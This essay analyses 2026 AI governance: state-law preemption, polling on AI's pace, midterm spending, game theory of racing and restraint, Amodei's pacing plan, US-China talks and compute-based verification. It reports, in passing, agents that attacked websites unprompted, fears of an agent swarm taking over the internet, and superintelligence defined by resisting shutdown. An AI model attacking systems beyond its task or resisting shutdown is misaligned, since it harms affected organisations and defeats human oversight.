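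Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the executive branch's attempts to override state AI laws is a statute. EPIC argues that the president and federal agencies cannot cancel state laws. The pressure has still worked in at least one state. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law that month despite CCIA's request for a veto.

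Companies have a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, on laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. This complaint supports uniform rules but not weak ones, since a strict national law would solve the problem as well as a lax one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a plan to suspend state powers for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

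### What pollsters asked

The American public is much more cautious about AI than its government. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys, each of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, though the results varied with the wording. When Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37 per cent said they were equally concerned and excited, while 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 55 per cent said harm and 34 per cent said good.

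People can dislike AI without wanting to limit it, so questions about its pace are more useful here. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of adults said AI is developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

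The table compares this poll with others that offered different choices. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) each report the organization's own survey. The Politico figures come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports the survey by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers the survey by Data for Progress, a progressive pollster.

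| Pollster and date | Sample | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter right |
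| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |

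Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Politico found 48 per cent for a pause when the alternative was to continue, while Quinnipiac found only 30 per cent for stopping when people could also choose to slow down. The 68 per cent support for a ban was for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines the ban with a pause, so some supporters may have wanted only the pause. The bill also defines superintelligence partly by its ability to resist being shut down, which few people would want in any machine. Bryson Gillette used a simpler definition and found a smaller majority.

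Americans also want to stay ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that most people think the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few want to stop it completely. A government can satisfy voters who want both a slower pace and a lead only if China also slows down. Safety rules create less conflict. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development.

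### The 2026 midterm elections

Lovely recounts that in February 2024 an OpenAI safety researcher told a group in a San Francisco bar that accelerationists were afraid of the wrong people. The researcher said that AI safety campaigners would never have power, but that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Josh Hawley could seriously damage the industry's plans. The midterms gave this prediction some support.

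AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $250 million on the elections. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Leading the Future, a group that wants light regulation, backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of the winners had safe seats. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has money from Anthropic, backed 17 candidates and 10 won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

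Industry spending was more successful in a primary. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding Leading the Future's campaign against regulation at least until the summer. He had given it $25 million and planned to give the same again, but backed out after OpenAI employees protested. In November he and Altman proposed limits on superintelligence.

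It is hard to know how many votes AI changed. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Yet the Cato Institute cites an October poll in which less than 1 per cent named them as the most important issue, and a Gallup poll that ranked them tenth out of eleven issues. A voter who cares most about prices can also consider AI a major factor, especially if a data centre might raise their electricity bill. Voters who called AI a major factor were more likely to vote for Democrats, but many of them would probably have done so anyway because it was a good year for the party.

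Politicians seem to have taken the larger number seriously. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. The best evidence from Congress is the change to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the most advanced models. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, about two weeks after the election, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which stricter state laws would remain in force.

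That change is still only to a bill, and the next Congress will find it hard to pass a law. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Public opinion has so far done much more to block the industry's proposals, such as the moratorium on state laws, than to get restrictions passed. Several states may act sooner, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

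### Who has acted against commercial interest

Governments have slowed or redirected AI for different reasons. The US government has limited chip sales for military advantage, and China controls which chatbots the public can use in order to keep political control. American towns have gone furthest in stopping data center construction, to protect their electricity and water. California and New York have acted out of fear of a catastrophe, but have placed little burden on developers. The European Union placed a larger burden on them with the AI Act, then postponed parts of it.

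Lovely is therefore right that governments have motives other than profit and that these sometimes win. But none of these governments has limited how capable AI may become. About eight in ten Americans want their government to protect employment, and concern about jobs has led to proposals for reporting rules in the United States and a few rulings on dismissals in China. Security concerns have led governments to do much more, but they are also governments' strongest reason to develop AI quickly.

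## Can rival developers and states hold back together?

"If we don't build it, someone else will" is probably the most common reason AI developers give for not slowing down. This argument applies only to a developer that stops alone, so it matters whether all of them would slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no lab can risk slowing down alone. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is also true in a more hopeful situation that game theorists call an assurance game.

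### Two games

The table shows both games for two developers. The first number in each pair is a developer's own result and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Assurance game: hold back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Assurance game: race | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2, though both would prefer 3. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

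In the assurance game, both rivals accept Aguirre's argument that a lone winner might lose control of what it had built, so each does best when both hold back. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the average payoff is 4p + (1 − p) for holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) for racing. Holding back is at least as good as racing if p is at least one half. Two developers in this game can therefore both hold back without a threat of punishment if each has good evidence that the other will.

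Such evidence is harder to get when there are more rivals. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and restraint fails if even one of them races. If each rival independently holds back with a probability of 90 per cent, all five hold back 59 per cent of the time, which is enough for the developer to hold back too. At 85 per cent each, all five hold back only 44 per cent of the time, and the developer should race.

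Rivals can also escape a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races for good. Cheating earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, while continued restraint earns 3 each time, so restraint is the better choice if there is at least a 50 per cent chance of another round. If it takes two rounds to discover the cheating, the chance must be at least 71 per cent. Quick inspections therefore make restraint easier, even between rivals who don't trust each other. But a developer that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest permanently won't care about later rounds.

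### What makes a race dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the danger as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. The teams also differ in enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

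If no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, each of n teams chooses the safety level

s = μ / (ne)

up to a maximum of 1. Here μ is how widely capability can vary compared with safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. But if the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take every precaution. Reducing hostility can therefore make a race safer even if nobody signs an agreement.

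Surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely in this model. If two teams know exactly how far apart they are, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, because any more caution would tempt the other team to overtake it by cutting corners. The average lead is a third of μ, so when μ and e are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when neither team knows anything.

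In November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining progress, which it described as a step towards a shared measure. In the model, telling rivals how close the race is makes it more dangerous. But the teams in the model can't make agreements. Real developers might, though they would need some way to measure a limit before they could agree on one. Publishing the figures will help if an agreement follows, but may do harm otherwise.

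### Which game the rivals are playing

A developer's public support for a common rule doesn't show which game it is in, because players in both games prefer joint restraint to a joint race. A better test is whether it would still race if it were sure the others had stopped.

The leading American developers increasingly talk as if they would hold back if their rivals did. OpenAI complained in November that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A player in an assurance game, who wants to hold back only if the others do, would have the same worry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that month that he could hardly imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Someone who believes this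 has little to gain from winning alone. But these statements don't prove that the companies would hold back, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to think it was ready to do so.

When President Trump signed a safety accord with technology companies in September, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If he is right, countries face a prisoner's dilemma or something worse, because each would race even if it were certain its rival had stopped.

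Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build AGI or superintelligence. Its policy concentrated on using AI throughout the economy. He warned that American talk of a race could start one, much as a false belief about Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project.

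Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of government policy still fits the adoption targets in China's "AI Plus" plan, but it fits Chinese companies less well. DeepSeek has long said that it wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company was aiming for superintelligence. The Chinese government could also change its mind quickly, as Stalin did about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore a good reason to find out what China wants before assuming the worst, but it doesn't guarantee that China would hold back.

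### A letter and a three-step plan

The attempts to slow down together began on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for tools to do so. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signers at the start. Willison later counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei.

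The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which means limiting its speed without stopping it. The signers thought society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi emphasises that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they believe no single company or country can slow development alone.

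The government had already shown that it could hold back particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use finished models but didn't stop either company from training the next ones.

In September, Amodei went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including the AI company Hugging Face's. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

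His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

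Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In game theory terms, this step gives rivals evidence about each other, the second sets a rule for them, and the third extends that rule to the rival that most worries the US government.

Amodei also changed his mind about timing. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument about research, but it overlooks that an agreement negotiated in 2023 might have had inspectors ready by 2026.

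Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. Musk's support was qualified. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse but would not address AI that improves itself inside a laboratory.

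The White House accord of September 29 addressed part of the first step. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text suggests that putting these steps into law may later make sense. The accord does not limit the speed of development, but an auditor who can check whether a company follows its own safety rules could later check whether it obeys a common limit.

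State politicians asked for more in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. They didn't want the framework to replace laws, but they expected AI to advance faster than legislators could act.

### Waiting before the next model

In November Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and give the government power to block risky training. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

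Such a wait would slow development most when progress was fastest. If a company needs 180 days to build each new model, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50 per cent longer. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would make the cycle ten times as long, and the company could produce only three or four models a year instead of 36. The rule would therefore slow development relatively little if Amodei is wrong about self-improvement. Its weak point is the phrase "much stronger", because a developer could argue that each new model was only slightly better than the last.

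Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His main reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His position resembles the one OpenAI took in 2023, that society can regulate the pace but can't refuse the technology altogether. However, the danger that China will build it first is a reason not to stop unilaterally, and it doesn't apply to a pause that China also observes. On his argument, such a pause is infeasible because it would be difficult to get China to agree and to check that it complies.

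### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI held back for a while. It paused training in September and cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A developer that cared only about winning would not have taken either step while its rivals were free to continue.

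But the pace of releases barely changed. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind, whose chief executive had supported the September call, released its fourth model in seven weeks on November 18. The independent tester Artificial Analysis titled its report *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell from a laboratory's releases whether it is holding back, which is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators. A company can release models that it finished training before it slowed down. It can also release nothing and keep making stronger models for its own use. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

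The companies also had strong reasons to continue. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a possible share offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. A chief executive who tells investors to expect rapid growth can sincerely want a slower industry, but will find it expensive to slow down first.

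### Cartels and conflicting motives

A joint slowdown by competitors can look like a cartel. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

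Public statements by several executives are weak evidence of a secret deal, and the continued releases make the accusation harder to believe. The legal risk is still an obstacle, because the assurance game requires rivals to learn one another's intentions and lawyers may advise them not to talk. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would avoid most of the problem, because no company would have to negotiate the limit with a competitor.

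Other critics think the leading companies want the rules for their own benefit. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) wrote that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat" because it protects companies that already lead. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, also criticised the industry, but she wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

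Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on what it restricts. If a safety audit cost every developer $20 million, Anthropic would hardly notice, but a start-up with sales of $40 million a year would spend half of that on the audit. Such a rule protects the leaders, whereas a cap on capability has the opposite effect, because it stops the leaders first and lets the others catch up. Trent's criticism therefore applies well to expensive paperwork required of everyone, but less well to a limit that only the two or three most advanced companies are likely to reach.

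### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American companies can't bring China into an agreement by themselves. When Xi Jinping met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, he listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) found no clear American response. By September 2026 the two governments were holding talks on AI. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called these their first such dialogue, but officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

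At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls AI "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial".

A channel like this could prevent a serious misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents had broken into several websites that summer, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know quickly that the attack wasn't deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who thinks the channel's usefulness depends on how the two sides define an "incident" and who answers at each end. VOA's *Trump–Xi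 talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) could not establish whether the channel was operating even in mid-November.

Neither president had agreed to slow down. Trump said after the summit that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He estimated that America led China by at least a year, and he didn't want to share its work. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the summit he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control.

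Chinese commentators rejected Amodei's essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while still restricting its access to chips. Chinese leaders could see agreeing to slow down under those restrictions as agreeing to stay behind the United States.

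The talks continued in November with modest results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could help each country recognise danger in its own models without revealing how to build better ones.

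According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on November 19 that people must always take part in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi publicly agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers more decisions, but it is harder to hold either government to it.

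The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough at the meeting between Trump and Xi, although China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened controls on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent's view that America's lead is its best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

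Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but he also thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. In the race model, a larger lead also lets the leader be more careful, because the rival is less able to overtake it. If America really is a year ahead, it could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. Trump, however, thinks a leader should never slow down.

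It is uncertain how long the United States could pause before China caught up. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. A six-month American pause would close most of the average gap, unless China slowed down too.

### Can anyone enforce a limit on computing power?

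A limit on AI has a chance of working because, for now, nobody can train the most advanced models in a basement. To train a model with 10²⁷ calculations, ten times the threshold in California's law, a developer would need about 290,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 100 days. This assumes each chip runs at a realistic 40 per cent of its maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The chips would use around 400 megawatts of electricity, as much as a fairly large city needs, which would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest site, xAI's Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts.

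The chips also come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory the chips require. Governments could therefore track chips from the factory in a way they could never track software. China is building its own supply chain, which will make this tracking harder over time, but Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind.

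A computing threshold separates training runs that need supervision from those that don't. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Amodei's June proposal would also use a computing threshold, above which models would need outside tests, as new aircraft do under aviation rules (ypyl, 2026, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the risks the proposal would cover, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

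However, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance keeps falling, so more models at that level will gradually fall below a fixed threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations to train today would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ in four years. A developer could train it in 100 days with about 4,500 H100 chips and 6 megawatts of power, which hundreds of companies could afford. The estimate is uncertain: over four years, the requirement would fall only elevenfold if the halving takes 14 months, but nearly 800-fold if it takes five. AI that speeds up AI research could make it fall faster still.

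OpenAI's proposal to base thresholds on perplexity would partly solve this, since a model wouldn't be exempt merely because it took little computing power to train. But inspectors need the model itself to measure perplexity, whereas they can estimate computing power from outside by counting chips and measuring electricity use. Perplexity is also a poor measure of abilities that a developer adds after the initial training. A sensible system would probably use computing power to decide whom to inspect, then test the models to decide what they may do.

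### How inspectors could check

Yonadav Shavit is one of several researchers who have worked out what inspection would involve. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run. To verify the record, inspectors would compare it with fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the run. Governments would also have to track who owned the chips, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

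Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has 500,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for such a run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of the 5,000. This works only for chips they know exist.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several independent methods, so that if one fails, another might still detect a violation. Some would use security features in the chips, some would use separate monitoring devices, and others would rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Much of this technology still needs to be developed and tested against hostile governments, which is why the signers of the July letter asked for tools before limits. Embedded evaluators could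 start sooner, but only in countries that let them in.

Smuggling makes it harder to know which chips exist. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could do about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days, which is enough to train a large model. But they would need almost 200 megawatts and would be easier to notice together than as individual shipments.

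Models that anyone can download are a different problem, because their developers can't recall them. In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives reported that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models of this kind because they were cheap and worked well (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Limits on future training wouldn't affect copies that companies already have.

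But these models lag behind the frontier, so they weaken limits on existing abilities much more than limits on new ones. Banning AI that can do what today's best downloadable models do would be pointless. A limit on superhuman AI could still work if it covered Chinese developers before they trained such a system. Their progress may also depend partly on American models. Anthropic has called for action against "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, though it says it has never wanted to ban downloadable models. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, a slowdown at the American frontier would slow them too.

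### The price of enforcement

Altman and his co-founders warned in 2023 that stopping superintelligence might require a global surveillance regime. Stopping today's training runs wouldn't require one, because governments would have to inspect only a few dozen data centres and the companies that supply them, which is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone's computer use. Banks already accept supervisors who work inside them, as Amodei points out, and this hasn't led to government control of all private spending.

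The objection is stronger if the limits are strict or must last a long time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips fit in two servers and cost roughly half a million dollars, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary companies. Even this threshold might have to fall as training got cheaper.

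Supporters of strict limits can reply that inspectors don't need to read anyone's conversations. They could check how many chips a data centre has and whether it is training a large model, and designers could build monitoring devices that reveal nothing else. This is a good answer to the concern about privacy, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about power. Whoever decides which training runs may proceed would have great influence over the economy, and an international agency could be hard for voters to remove. Public reports, a right to appeal and limits that expire unless legislatures renew them would reduce that danger, but would also make the limits less dependable.

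Even with no limits on AI, governments would gain power if they or a few companies controlled superintelligence. Anyone who fears surveillance therefore has to weigh data centre inspections against how the owner of a superhuman system could monitor people. Inspection is the lesser threat while only very large facilities can train such systems. This would be much less clear once a few thousand chips were enough, so the best time to agree on limits is while the training runs that need supervision are still enormous.
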